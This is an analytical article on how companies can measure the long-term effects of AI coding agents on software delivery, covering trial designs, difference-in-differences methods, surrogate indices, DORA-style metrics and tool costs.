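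Tools also improve while researchers study them. METR's first trial used models from the first half of 2025, and by that August developers were turning to agents such as Claude Code. The ten returning developers had also had months to practise, and they chose their tasks differently, so better models may not explain all of the change in their results. Longer studies have the same problem, because a tool can change partway through. If a tool saves 5% of developers' time in the first six months and a new version saves 25% in the next six, the yearly average of 15% describes neither version and would mislead a company deciding what to buy next.

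AI may also change which tasks people choose to do. Some developers told METR that with agents they took on different work that suited the tool. Others said the finished work differed, for example in its tests or documentation. A trial that times the same tasks with and without AI misses the benefit if a developer uses an agent to build something that would otherwise not have been worth the effort. It can also miss a drawback if the extra work is not worth having.

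These errors don't reliably cancel out. A two-week trial with keen volunteers on a new project will probably overstate the tool's benefits, while a trial in which experienced users have to give up their agents for half their tasks will probably understate them. Two companies could therefore run honest pilots of the same product and reach opposite conclusions.

### Hours that developers believe they save

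Many companies prefer to ask developers how much time AI saves rather than measure it. In the trials, developers' estimates were too low in one case and too high in another. The freelancers in the Copilot experiment estimated the tool's benefit at 35%, but it had cut their time by 56%. METR's developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. It had increased their time by 19%.

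Using the tool had hardly changed their minds, so a survey at the end of a pilot may record little more than people's initial hopes. Outsiders did no better when Becker and colleagues asked them to predict the result. On average, 34 economists expected savings of 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts expected 38%.

The same developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, which is harder to estimate because nobody does the same task twice, so the developer has to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. Some also found working with AI less tiring, and easier work may feel faster.

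Yearly surveys by Atlassian, DX's owner, show how much such estimates can change. Atlassian (2024) found that two out of three developers had not yet noticed significant gains from AI. *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC*, also from Atlassian, puts the share who saved any time that year at 38%. Atlassian (2025) reported that 99% were saving time and 68% were saving more than ten hours a week. In 2026 the share who saved ten hours or more fell to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

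Ten hours is a quarter of a 40-hour week. If the 2025 answers were accurate, the average developer was saving at least 6.8 hours a week, even if everyone who reported saving less than ten hours saved nothing. For 2026, the same calculation gives at least 2.6 hours. Developers could have lost that much benefit in a year only if something had gone badly wrong, but pull requests per engineer at DX's customers rose over roughly the same period.

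With more than 1,100 respondents, chance would normally move a result by no more than about three percentage points, so it can't explain the drop. Differences in who was surveyed may explain some of it. Atlassian surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries in 2025, and a smaller group in 2026. The 2026 group had just over 1,100 professionals and about 400 managers, according to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), a Swiss report in German.

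Developers may also have started to count different things. In 2026, 87% still agreed that AI helps them write and deliver code faster, but 65% reported extra work reviewing AI-written code. Some who used to report the hours saved on typing may now subtract the hours spent checking. Others may have used AI for so long that they no longer remember how long the work took before. The 2026 figure could then be more accurate than the 2025 one, even if the tools had become more useful.

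InfoQ reports that only 28% of the survey's respondents noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI, while Inside IT reports that 72% noticed more friction. These figures add up to 100%, so the 72% probably includes people who noticed no difference.

Atlassian's customers include the managers who pay for these tools, and 60% of employees in the survey said their company treats AI use as a sign of productivity. People in such companies have a reason to exaggerate how much time they save, at least when their employer asks. A pilot that relied on self-reported savings could have concluded in 2025 that the tool saved a day or more each week, and in 2026 that it rarely did.

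### The J-curve as an explanation and an excuse

When figures get worse after a company adopts AI, managers can point to the J-curve, a pattern in which performance first falls and later rises above its starting level. In the report that contains its return calculator, Google expects most companies to go through this. It calls the dip the "tuition cost of transformation" and gives three causes:

- Teams take time away from their usual work to learn the tools and change their habits.
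- Developers have to check more code, and they don't fully trust it. Google calls this the verification tax.
- Testing and approval have to expand to handle the larger volume of changes.

The explanation is reasonable. DORA says it has found the same pattern when companies adopt continuous delivery or build internal platforms. Google warns that projects often fail because managers mistake the learning phase for failure and withdraw funding. DORA's 2024 and 2025 surveys are consistent with a recovery in speed, though not in stability, but the surveys did not follow the same teams over time.

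Google presents the J-curve as a "conceptual model". Its graph has no dates or amounts, and Google describes the depth of the dip and the time to recovery as unpredictable. Both depend on the company, including how good its testing is and how readily its people learn. Leaving out specifics is probably honest, but it gives companies no prediction they could check.

The three causes also differ in how long they last. Learning a tool and rebuilding a test system mostly happen once, but developers have to check AI-written code for as long as they merge it. The curve turns upwards only if the time saved on writing grows faster than the time spent on checking. Waiting alone won't make that happen, but better tests or more reliable models could.

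The dip does not always come first. The freelancers using Copilot were faster within their first two hours, and the Cursor projects gained at first but later lost the gain. A company that expects a dip followed by growth might take an early rise as proof that it has avoided the dip, just before its repair costs begin.

Without a deadline for recovery, a team can use the J-curve to excuse any drop in output. It can attribute low output in month three to the expected dip, and in month nine to a deeper one. By month fifteen, it can attribute low output to learning a new generation of agents. Google earns more if its customers treat their losses as an investment, although it also advises them to watch lead time and change failure rate for signs of trouble.

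Two hypothetical teams show why the excuse is hard to refute early on. Both start with an output of 100, which represents the planned work that reaches users in a normal month, and both adopt the same agent.

| Month | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 | 90 | 99 | 108 | 114 | 120 |
| Team B | 100 | 90 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 80 |

At month three the teams have the same output for the same reasons. By month 18 those reasons have changed:

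| Effect on monthly output | Both teams, month 3 | Team A, month 18 | Team B, month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster writing | +15 | +28 | +16 |
| Learning the tool | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking AI-written code | −10 | −6 | −15 |
| Slow tests and releases | −7 | 0 | −7 |
| Repairing earlier AI-written code | 0 | −2 | −14 |
| Output | 90 | 120 | 80 |

Team A spent the middle of the year speeding up its tests and keeping its changes small, which made checking easier. Team B kept its release process the same and merged larger and larger changes. Its developers learned to use the agent as well as Team A's did, but the agent's code needed more checking and repairs each month. A pilot that ended at month three would have produced the same report for both teams, and either manager could have written that the team was in the expected dip.

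If output moves in a straight line between the months shown, Team A returns to its old level soon after month 6 but doesn't make up the work it lost until around month 11. By month 18, Team A has gained a little more than one month's work, while Team B has lost almost two and a half. A company that judged Team A at month 6 would see a loss and might cancel a tool that was about to raise the team's output.

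A company can avoid this by writing down, before adoption, a recovery date and the output level the team has to reach by then. If the company had chosen an output of 100 by month nine, Team A would have passed with 108 and Team B would have failed with 86. Month six would have been too early because the teams were only ten points apart, and ordinary monthly variation in output can easily be that large.

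Nobody can predict how long a recovery takes, so the company has to base the date for deciding whether to keep the tool on how much it is willing to lose. By month nine, Team B has lost a total of 84% of a normal month's output. A company that can't accept that loss needs an earlier date, which raises the risk of dropping a tool that would have proved useful later. The date should stay the same if the supplier releases a new version, or each release will delay the decision.

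The tool could still be useful if Team B missed the date. The team could fix its release process, which loses it seven points a month, and start merging smaller changes. But its managers could no longer say that the figures will improve by themselves. They would have to name the change they expect to help or stop paying for the tool.

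## What study design can show a long-term effect?

In the example of the two teams, Team B's output fell from 100 to 80 in 18 months. That drop alone doesn't show that the agent did harm, because without the agent output might have fallen to 70 or risen to 110. To measure a tool's effect, a study has to estimate what the same teams would have delivered in the same months without it, using other teams, other tasks or other months for comparison.

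### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Suppose some of a company's teams adopt a coding agent, and a year later their average has risen from 20 deployments a month to 26. A before-and-after comparison credits the agent with all six. But other things may have changed at the company that year. The teams that didn't adopt the agent went through the same changes, and their average rose from 20 to 23. Difference-in-differences subtracts their rise from the adopters' rise:

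(26 − 20) − (23 − 20) = +3 deployments a month

*Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) traces the method back to the 1840s. The method assumes **parallel trends**, meaning that without the agent, the adopters' average would have changed by the same amount as the other teams' average did. The two groups may start at different levels.

If the groups start at different levels, the estimated effect depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number of deployments or the same percentage. Suppose the adopters went from 40 to 52 deployments while the others went from 20 to 23. In deployments, the effect is 12 − 3 = +9. In percentages, the others grew by 15%, which would have taken the adopters to 46, so the effect is +6. The data can't show which is right, so researchers should choose before they see the results, or pick groups that start at similar levels.

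They also have to decide whether to weight teams equally, so that a team of 4 counts as much as a team of 40, or by size. Baker and colleagues point out that the two averages measure different things. A company that pays for a licence per developer will usually want to weight by size.

Subtracting one group's change from the other's doesn't isolate a tool's effect when people sort themselves into the groups. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) compared heavy and light users of AI tools at one company. The heavy users' measured productivity rose by 61.3% and the light users' fell by 11.4%, and the paper calls the gap of 72.7 percentage points "a robust treatment effect". It had matched the groups on their earlier performance, but matching can't remove differences that arise later. For example, a developer who moves to a big new feature writes more code and uses AI more, while one who moves to planning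 work does less of both. Light use of a tool can hardly explain an 11% fall in output, so something else must have separated the groups. He et al. also sorted developers by how much they used AI, but they treat the result only as a description, because high output may cause heavy use as well as result from it.

### What earlier data can and can't confirm

Researchers usually check for parallel trends by comparing the groups in the months before adoption. If the adopters' output was already growing faster, the assumption looks doubtful. At the company that doubled its pull requests, the output of future light and average users followed the same trend as that of developers who never adopted AI, but the output of future heavy users did not. Relative to the never-adopters, heavy users' output varied between about half and 1.8 times its level in the month before adoption, without rising steadily.

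Passing this check is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the adopters' average was rising faster than the others' by 0.25 deployments each month, for reasons unrelated to AI. Over the six months before adoption, the gap would widen by only 1.5 deployments. With ten teams in each group, chance alone can easily put the averages two deployments apart in any month, so the check would probably miss the drift. Over the following year, the same drift would add 3 deployments, which is the whole effect in the example. *Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) found that the usual tests often have too little statistical power to detect such drifts, and that keeping only the studies that pass can make the bias worse.

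Trends can also diverge at the moment of adoption. The documentation of the did package, a program for this kind of analysis, warns that parallel trends in the past don't show that the trends will stay parallel. A team might adopt an agent because it just got a new manager and a tight deadline, and its earlier record wouldn't show that.

The months before adoption must also be free of the tool's influence. If a company announces in March that agents will arrive in June, developers may put off tedious work until then. Output then drops in April and May, and the recovery after June looks like a gain from the tool. Baker and colleagues advise using the announcement date as the start if the announcement changes behaviour.

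Some companies can find adoption dates that were set for reasons unrelated to delivery. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which studies employment, uses the date of each firm's first scheduled contract review with GitHub after Copilot's launch. A large company might use the dates when its divisions' software licences are due for renewal. This works only if delivery wasn't already changing differently in the divisions with early renewal dates.

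### When teams adopt at different times

Few companies give the tool to every adopting team at the same time. Suppose every team would make 20 deployments a month without the tool, and the tool adds 2 a month in a team's first quarter of use and 6 a month in its second.

| Monthly deployments | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team, adopts in quarter 2 | 20 | 22 | 26 |
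| Late team, adopts in quarter 3 | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Team that never adopts | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Between the second and third quarters, the late team gains 2 deployments and the team that never adopts gains none, so comparing them gives the correct effect, +2. The early team gains 4 in the same period because its benefit is still growing. Using the early team as the control gives 2 − 4 = −2, which wrongly suggests that the tool reduces deployments.

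Teams often adopt a tool at different times. For years, researchers analysed such data with a regression that gives each team and each month its own baseline. *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time Periods* (Callaway and Sant'Anna, 2026) explains that this regression mixes valid comparisons with invalid ones. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method calculates a separate effect in each later month for each group of teams that adopted together, then averages these effects. It uses as controls only teams that never adopted or had not adopted yet.

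Alenezi tested the methods on 5,000 simulated teams, 30% of which never adopted AI. Alenezi also simulated each adopting team without AI, so the true effect was known.

| Method | Effect on change failure rate | Effect on deployment frequency |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | +4.1 points | +21% |
| Before and after, adopters only | +4.5 points | +22% |
| Standard regression | +3.8 points | +18% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | +4.3 points | +21% |

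The before-and-after comparison was fairly accurate here, but only because little else changed in the simulated year. Its error on the failure rate arose because defects were becoming more common in all teams. The error would be much larger at a real company that reorganised its departments or replaced its test system.

The choice of method also changed the estimate at the company that doubled its pull requests. In the simplest model used by He and colleagues, adopting AI increased pull requests by 42% on average. When they allowed for month-by-month changes across the whole company, the estimate fell to 22%. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. The researchers think these two figures are too low, because the methods treat the company-wide surge of early 2026 as unrelated to AI. All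 the estimates are positive, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

### Four designs

A company that hasn't rolled out a tool yet can avoid much of this by deciding at random who gets it and when. The table compares three randomised designs with the main option for a company that can't randomise.

| Design | Unit | Length | Can measure | Breaks when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
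| Staggered rollout in random order | Team, or group of teams | A year or more | Delivery and code quality, while some teams still wait | Teams influence each other or staff move; the last teams start too soon |
| Delayed access for a random group | Team, or group of teams | 12 to 18 months | Delivery and code quality over the whole wait | Waiting teams use AI secretly, or managers end the wait early |
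| Random assignment of tasks | Single task | Weeks or months, plus follow-up | Time per task, and later defects in its code | Developers hold tasks back; effects reach the whole team |
| Interrupted time series | One company, month by month | At least a year on each side | Any company-wide measure | Something else changes at the same time |

**A staggered rollout in random order** suits a company that plans to give everyone the tool anyway. The company assigns the start dates at random. Athey and Imbens (2018) showed in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* that with random dates, even the standard difference-in-differences estimator gives an unbiased estimate of a weighted average of the tool's effects, though the weights may not be the ones the company would choose.

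In a staggered rollout, a company can measure the tool's effect only while some teams are still without it. Suppose a quarter of the teams start in January, a quarter in April, a quarter in July and the rest in October. Every team has the tool from October, so the company can measure the effect for at most nine months, and the nine-month estimate compares only the first group with the last. To measure the effect after a year, the company has to keep the last group waiting for longer than a year.

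In Alenezi's simulation, 12 teams were enough to detect the effect on deployment frequency. Detecting the rise of about four points in the change failure rate took about 48 teams, and showing that this rise differed between strong and weak teams took nearly 400. The simulation assumed perfect records, and detecting the one-point rise in the earlier example would take far more data.

**Delayed access** gives the longest clean comparison. Half of the teams get the tool now and the other half get it in 12 or 18 months, and the company compares them throughout the wait. Online platforms already run tests this long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 experts from platforms and universities, lists experiments at Facebook and Pinterest that lasted more than a year. Such tests are harder to sustain with coding tools, because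 developers without the tool know that their colleagues have it, whereas Facebook users rarely know that they haven't received a new feature. Microsoft ended its Copilot experiment early for this reason.

Hidden use of AI tools by teams still waiting for access makes the effect look smaller. Suppose a tool adds 6 deployments a month to a team that uses it, 90% of the teams with access use it, and 40% of the waiting teams use something similar through personal accounts. Use then differs by only 50 percentage points between the groups, so the measured difference is 0.5 × 6 = 3 deployments a month. Dividing 3 by 0.5 recovers the 6, provided that the personal tools are as good as the company's and access changes delivery only through use. This correction also requires knowing how many waiting teams use such tools, and people who break a rule seldom report it. The company is more likely to find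 out from an anonymous survey that promises nobody will face consequences than from managers.

**Random assignment of tasks**, the design of METR's trials, needs the fewest people because each developer works both with and without AI. It directly measures how long a task takes, but it can't measure AI's effect on anything the tasks share, such as the review queue or the code itself. If AI-written changes make a file harder to work on, the next developer to edit it works more slowly whether or not that task allows AI. A company can still extend the trial by marking the changes from each task and counting the defects traced to them over the following year.

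**An interrupted time series** is what remains for a company that adopted a tool everywhere on one date. It extends the old trend and looks for a break:

deployments in month t = a + b × t + c × after + d × months since adoption

Here "after" is 0 before adoption and 1 from then on, b is the old trend, c is the jump at adoption and d is the change in slope. Suppose the company's deployments had risen steadily from 14 a month to 20 in the year before adoption and reached 26 a year after it. The old trend would also have led to 26, so the estimated effect is zero. The estimated effect for the same rise from 20 to 26 is therefore +6, +3 or zero, depending on the comparison.

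The design's main weakness is that the estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed around that date. He and colleagues didn't try to estimate the effect of the technology chief's order to double output, because it applied to everyone from the same date and its effect couldn't be separated from those of other company-wide changes. Automated review, for example, spread after the order and affected pull requests whether or not their authors used AI. The estimate is more believable if the company also tracks a part of the business that can't use the tool, perhaps for legal reasons, and finds no break there.

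If a company has enough teams, the best choice is a staggered rollout in which the last group waits at least a year for the tool. The early groups reveal serious problems quickly, and the last group provides the long-term comparison. A company with five teams can't do this convincingly. It would learn more from a task trial and a carefully kept time series, though neither will settle the long-term question.

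### Spillover and people who move

All the comparisons between teams assume that one team's tool doesn't affect another team's results. Baker and colleagues mention this assumption in a footnote, but it often fails in software companies because teams share reviewers, test machines, code libraries and release dates.

In the earlier example, the adopters went from 20 to 26 deployments a month while the other teams went from 20 to 23. The adopters' extra pull requests could have slowed down shared reviewers, reducing the other teams' deployments by 2 a month. In that case, every team would have reached 25 without the tool, so the true effect is +1 for each adopter and −2 for each other team. Comparing the two groups' gains gives an effect of +3, but if the groups are the same size, the company as a whole deploys less than it would have without the tool.

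Spillover can also hide a benefit. If adopters use their agent to speed up the shared test system, all the teams gain, and subtracting the non-adopters' change removes that gain from the estimate.

Randomising larger units, such as all the teams that share a group of reviewers and a release process, reduces the tool's effect on teams that don't have it yet. Using larger units leaves fewer to compare, so the estimate becomes less precise. Some interaction between units always remains, but a company can count how many reviews cross from one group to the other. If teams with the tool do a third of the reviews for teams still waiting for it, the comparison is unreliable.

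Staff moves also blur the groups. A developer who joins a waiting team after six months with an agent brings along new habits and perhaps a personal account. The safest analysis keeps each team in its assigned group and reports how many people moved. Repeating the analysis with only those who stayed also helps. At the company He and colleagues studied, the 246 developers who were active at both the start and the end raised their output 2.15-fold, slightly more than the average, so a change in who worked there did not produce the doubling.

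### What makes AI tools harder to study

**Almost no developers still work without AI tools.** *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) explains that once every unit has the treatment, methods that need a comparison group can't estimate its effect in later periods. In the study by He and colleagues, only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last model release covered, and people who hold out that long are unlikely to resemble those who adopted earlier. Taking the tools away from randomly chosen teams would restore the comparison, but METR's trouble in recruiting developers suggests that many would refuse or leave.

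**The tool changes every few months.** At the same company, average spending on Claude Code per developer rose from $42 a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, Cursor fell out of use and three new models arrived. He and colleagues tested whether AI users pulled further ahead of non-users after each release. The estimated changes were +17%, −1% and −22%, none clearly different from zero. As a check, they ran the same test for August 2025, when no model was released, and estimated a change of +9%. These estimates are too noisy to show which model helped.

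Sigerson and colleagues describe the same difficulty on online platforms, where a long experiment often measures the effect of a sequence of versions. A company should therefore decide which of two effects it wants to know. It can measure the effect of a year's access to whatever tool was current, which helps it decide whether to keep paying. A buyer would prefer to know the effect of today's version over the coming year, but a newer version will have replaced it by the time anyone has measured that effect.

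Delayed access has an advantage for showing long-term effects if the company keeps measuring after the wait ends, when all the teams use the same version of the tool. Any gap that remains comes from what happened during the wait, including the early teams' practice with the tool and the code written with it. If the early teams still deliver more slowly despite their extra practice, that code is a likely reason.

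**AI-written code is hard to identify.** The company in He and colleagues' study labelled pull requests that it attributed to AI, and by the end about 90% of pull requests had the label. The researchers didn't know how the company applied it, so they used the tools' own logs for their main estimates. They counted a developer as an AI user in any month when the developer accepted at least one line from Cursor or had any recorded use of Claude Code. These logs miss the use of tools that the company doesn't pay for.

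Missing labels distort the comparison most when most code is AI-written. Suppose 90 of 100 changes come from AI but only 60 are labelled as such. The 40 unlabelled changes then include 30 from AI. If AI-written changes fail 8% of the time and the others 4%, the unlabelled group will fail 7% of the time, so the measured difference will be one percentage point instead of four.

Even if every line were correctly labelled as written by AI or by a person, the comparison would not be fair, because people choose which work to give to an agent. If they keep the riskiest changes for themselves, AI-written code will look safer than it is. A study that assigns access to AI tools at random avoids both problems. It compares everything the two groups delivered, so nobody has to identify who or what wrote each line.

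### Comparisons that are still possible

Most companies have already decided whether to use AI coding tools. They still have to decide how much to spend on them, how soon to upgrade and how much of their output to check, and they can randomise all three.

To compare **more access with less**, a company can give randomly chosen teams different monthly budgets for agents. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the heaviest users roughly tripled their output within nine months of adoption and the lightest users gained nothing, but the developers had chosen how much to use the tools. Assigning budgets at random would show how much of that difference the tools caused. A budget affects only teams that would otherwise exceed it, so the lower budget has to be less than its teams would otherwise spend.

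To compare one generation of a tool with the next, a company can give a new version to half of its teams immediately and to the rest three months later. Few developers will object to such a short wait, but the study then measures only a three-month effect. To measure a longer one, the company can keep the same teams one version behind for a year or more. Both groups move to newer versions during that time, but the gap between their versions stays roughly the same, as long as the supplier keeps the older version available.

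To compare **one workflow with another**, a company can vary how teams use the same tool. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that complexity rose about half as much in projects that had instruction files for their agents, but those projects had chosen to write the files. A company could instead add the files to randomly selected repositories, or randomly choose which low-risk changes need a human reviewer. Workflow comparisons are probably the most useful for long-term questions, because a rule about review can stay the same for two years while the models change. They also fit the statistical methods, which assume that a unit keeps its treatment once it has started. In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' company repositories, projects added AI configuration but hardly ever removed it, whereas developers' use of a tool starts and stops from month to month.

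None of these comparisons shows whether AI as a whole is worth its cost. If a larger and a smaller budget produce the same deliveries, the company learns that the extra money was wasted, but not whether the smaller budget was wasted too.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A company may need to decide after three months although it cares about the effect after 18. Cancer researchers have a similar problem, and they sometimes use the size of a tumour in place of survival. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such early measures, called surrogates, into a single prediction of the late outcome. In the simplest version, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on each early measure in an experiment. From older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, they estimate how much weight each measure deserves. Then they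 multiply and add:

predicted late effect = sum of (effect on each early measure × its weight)

As an invented example, suppose a company's old records show that a 10% rise in a service's complexity was associated with a 3% longer lead time a year later, and that a fall of 10 percentage points in the share of changes reviewed by a person was associated with a 2% longer lead time. In a three-month trial, an agent raises complexity by 20% and lowers the share of changes reviewed by a person by 15 points. The predicted increase in lead time is 2 × 3% + 1.5 × 2% = 9%.

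The prediction is valid under three assumptions, and AI tools strain the last two:

- **The experiment compares like with like.** Random assignment takes care of this.
- **The whole late effect passes through the early measures.** If the agent also leaves developers with a weaker understanding of the code, and neither measure captures that, the true slowdown will exceed 9%. Athey and colleagues point out that the experiment and the old records can't test this assumption, because neither contains the treatment and the late outcome together.
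- **The old relationship still holds.** The company's records describe code that people wrote and maintained. If agents cope better with tangled code, complexity will matter less than it used to.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a California job-training programme that ran in four places. They learned the weights in three of them and predicted the effect in the fourth, Riverside. Their estimate from six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments was close to the measured effect on employment over nine years, and it was more precise than an estimate from the long-term data. They suggest that researchers build a library of early measures that have worked in past studies. A library for coding agents would first require long studies. The Cursor study estimated how complexity affects the output of code, but only one month ahead.

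Elsewhere the method's record is mixed. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, checked it against nine long trials in development economics and found that its estimates were too low. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how they can also be too high. If a hidden cause drives both the early measure and the late outcome, the link between them in the old records overstates the effect of one on the other. For example, strong teams may have both simple code and short lead times, in which case simplifying a weak team's code would shorten its lead times by less than the method estimates.

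Online platforms have the most experience with early measures, and their results are fairly encouraging. Sigerson and colleagues' participants agreed that effects rarely change sign over time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) examined 200 tests at Netflix and found that a decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. It concluded that running more, shorter tests was worth the loss of reliability. That trade-off suits a company that runs hundreds of tests a year and can easily undo changes. It suits the choice of a coding tool less well, because a software company makes that choice only once or twice a year and the code written with the tool remains in use.

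Sigerson and colleagues found that short-term and long-term effects have opposite signs most often when a change affects quality. For example, Facebook stopped using some quality signals, including the one against clickbait, to rank content for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. A coding agent that writes more code of lower quality could also help at first and hurt later, and the gain in the Cursor projects faded after two months.

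Early measures also stop predicting long-term outcomes once people optimize for them. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds a link between activity in the first week and activity two months later, then sends users a notification every seven days. First-week activity rises, but the link no longer holds. Similarly, a team told to keep its complexity score low can have an agent split up its long functions, even if that doesn't make the code easier to change.

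The participants often preferred the early value of the outcome itself to an elaborate index that nobody could explain to managers. That choice is sensible for lead time or deployment frequency, but it works badly for rare events, such as serious failures, and for radical changes to a product. A company therefore needs at least one long comparison to check whether its early figures correctly predicted the direction of the long-term effect. One comparison isn't enough to estimate the weights in an index, because doing that from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as the index has early measures.

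## Which measures should a long-term study record, and when?

Over two years, the tool, its price and half the team may change. A company therefore has to choose measures that will still mean the same thing at the end of the study, and start recording them before it adopts the tool. The fourteen measures below cover delivery, code, people, users and money. The company's systems already hold most of the data.

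| Measure | Formula | Data source | How often | False reading it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lead time | Median time from a change's first commit to production | Version control, deployment log | Monthly | More code looks like faster delivery |
| Deployment frequency | Deployments ÷ weeks, with unplanned ones shown separately | Deployment log | Monthly | Emergency repairs look like speed |
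| Failed deployment recovery time | Median and longest time from a failed deployment to a working service | Deployment and incident logs | Quarterly | Quick repairs hide a few long outages |
| Change failure rate | Deployments that need immediate repair ÷ all deployments, by type of change | Deployment and incident logs | Quarterly, after a 90-day wait | More failures look like riskier changes when there are only more deployments |
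| Deployment rework rate | Unplanned repair deployments ÷ all deployments | Deployment log | Quarterly | Clean releases hide old faults that surface later |
| Failures by severity | Number at each level, and user-hours lost | Incident log | Quarterly | A steady rate hides more interruptions |
| Review wait | Median time from opening a pull request to the first human review, with the share that got none | Code-hosting site | Monthly | The queue looks shorter because people stopped reviewing |
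| Pull request size | Median lines changed | Code-hosting site | Monthly | A steady number of pull requests hides more review work |
| Complexity | Mean cognitive complexity of functions added or changed, and the service's total | Static analysis | Quarterly | Old code hides worse new code |
| Traced defects | Changes linked to a bug within six months ÷ all changes | Version control, bug tracker | Twice a year | Code that deploys cleanly looks sound |
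| Repair drill | People who fix and explain a planted fault within an hour ÷ people who tried | Test copy of the service | Twice a year | Good delivery figures hide code that nobody understands |
| Request-to-release time | Median time from accepting a request to releasing the result | Task tracker, deployment log | Monthly | An unchanged lead time hides faster writing |
| Successful features | Released features that met a goal set beforehand: number, and share of all released | Product analytics | Quarterly | More features look like more value |
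| Cost per successful feature | (Pay + AI licences and usage fees + other tool costs) ÷ successful features | Payroll, suppliers' bills | Quarterly | Hours saved on writing look like money saved |

The company should record the delivery and code measures separately for each service. It should start with the five DORA metrics because they cover both speed and failures and need only records that most teams keep. Lead time leaves out most of the time spent writing code, so the company should also record the time from request to release. The two can differ a lot. Plandek's *2026 Engineering Productivity Benchmarks* (2026), from a firm that sells delivery analytics, reports that fully agentic teams cut their cycle time by 16% in six months but their "lead time to value", a broader measure, by only 4%.

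A study that records review wait should also record the share of changes that nobody reviewed. Without that share, the shorter waits at the company that doubled its pull requests would look like faster reviewing. A comparison by He and colleagues also set AI-written pull requests against others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the order to double output, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and drew 9% more human comments, differences that an average over all pull requests would have hidden.

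A long-term study needs only two repository measures, code complexity and traced defects. Complexity is worth recording because it rose in the Cursor projects by more than their growth explained, whereas warnings grew roughly in line with the code. Traced defects take time to appear, but unlike complexity, they count actual faults. Code churn is left out because it is unclear whether a higher figure is good or bad.

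The repair drill measures whether people can still change the code safely, but its results are noisy. A company with 20 services that tested three people on each could reliably detect a fall in the success rate from 70% to 45%, but not a fall to 60%. In the 2025 report from DORA, Matt Beane, a management researcher who studies automation and skill, argues that companies should measure skill alongside productivity. Beane, who also runs a firm that works on both, suggests using AI to analyse developers' exchanges with their AI tools. That would be cheaper than a drill and cover everyone, but it would show how people talk to an agent and give only weak evidence of what they could repair. Many developers would also regard it as surveillance.

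The measures include successful features because users may gain nothing from extra releases. Google cites research that only about a third of released features increase revenue. Suppose the online shop's team released 20 features a quarter before it adopted an agent, and 7 met their goals. It now releases 30, and 8 meet their goals. The success rate has fallen from 35% to 27%, but users get one more useful feature a quarter, so the study should record both the rate and the number of successes. Tracking users also matters because DORA's 2025 survey found that AI adoption was more favorably associated with team performance where teams focused on their users, and could be negatively associated with it where they did not.

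### What does the tool cost?

Google's return calculator uses this formula for direct costs:

direct costs = (licence + usage fees + training) × staff + infrastructure

The sample figures give ($250 + $80 + $9,600) × 500 + $100,000 = $5,065,000 a year. Google adds $3.3 million for the early dip, assuming the company loses 15% of its technical work for three months. The 39% return is based on the total cost of about $8.4 million.

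The $80 a year for usage fees is far too low for a company that uses agents heavily. At the company He and colleagues studied, Claude Code alone cost an average of $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $10,300 a year. Replacing the $80 with that figure raises the investment to $13.5 million and turns the 39% return into a loss of about 14%. Google also suggests testing a conservative scenario, for example by multiplying the benefits by 0.8 and the costs by 1.5, which turns its sample's original 39% return into a 26% loss. Developers who use agents that much may save more than the eighth of their time that Google assumes, so these calculations don't prove that the tools lose money, only that the usage fee can determine whether the return is positive.

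The bill for AI tools can rise even when the price per token (a small unit of text by which suppliers charge) falls, if developers use many more tokens. At He and colleagues' company, the bill rose steeply. Google concludes that the main cost is now checking and training, because the price of querying a model of a given quality fell 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024, but that fall is weak evidence without knowing how many tokens developers use.

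Discounts also make AI costs harder to measure. Shore's *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?* describes one manager who spends $6,000 to $8,000 per engineer per month, and another whose engineers each use thousands of dollars' worth of tokens on a $200 subscription. Shore advises modelling both higher and lower future prices, which a study can do later only if it records the number of tokens as well as the bill.

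The cost measure in the table includes developers' pay, so there is no need to estimate how many hours they spend checking AI-written code. Those hours are already in the payroll, and they reduce the number of features. At Google's figure of $176,000 a year each, six developers cost $264,000 a quarter. If they produce 7 successful features in that quarter, each costs $37,700. If they produce 8 after adopting AI tools, with AI fees of $856 per developer per month, each costs $34,900. With fees of $6,000 per developer per month, each would cost $46,500. A difference of one feature in a quarter may be chance, so the company should compare whole years.

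### When can each effect appear?

A company should collect at least six months of data from before adoption, and a full year if its records allow, because holidays and busy seasons affect deployments. It should then review the results at four fixed points.

| Reading | Effects that can appear | Still too early for |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Early burst or learning dip, larger pull requests, longer review waits, rising AI fees | Failure rates, lasting gains |
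| 6 months | Whether the early burst faded, trend in complexity, complete failure figures for the first three months | Traced defects, yearly cost |
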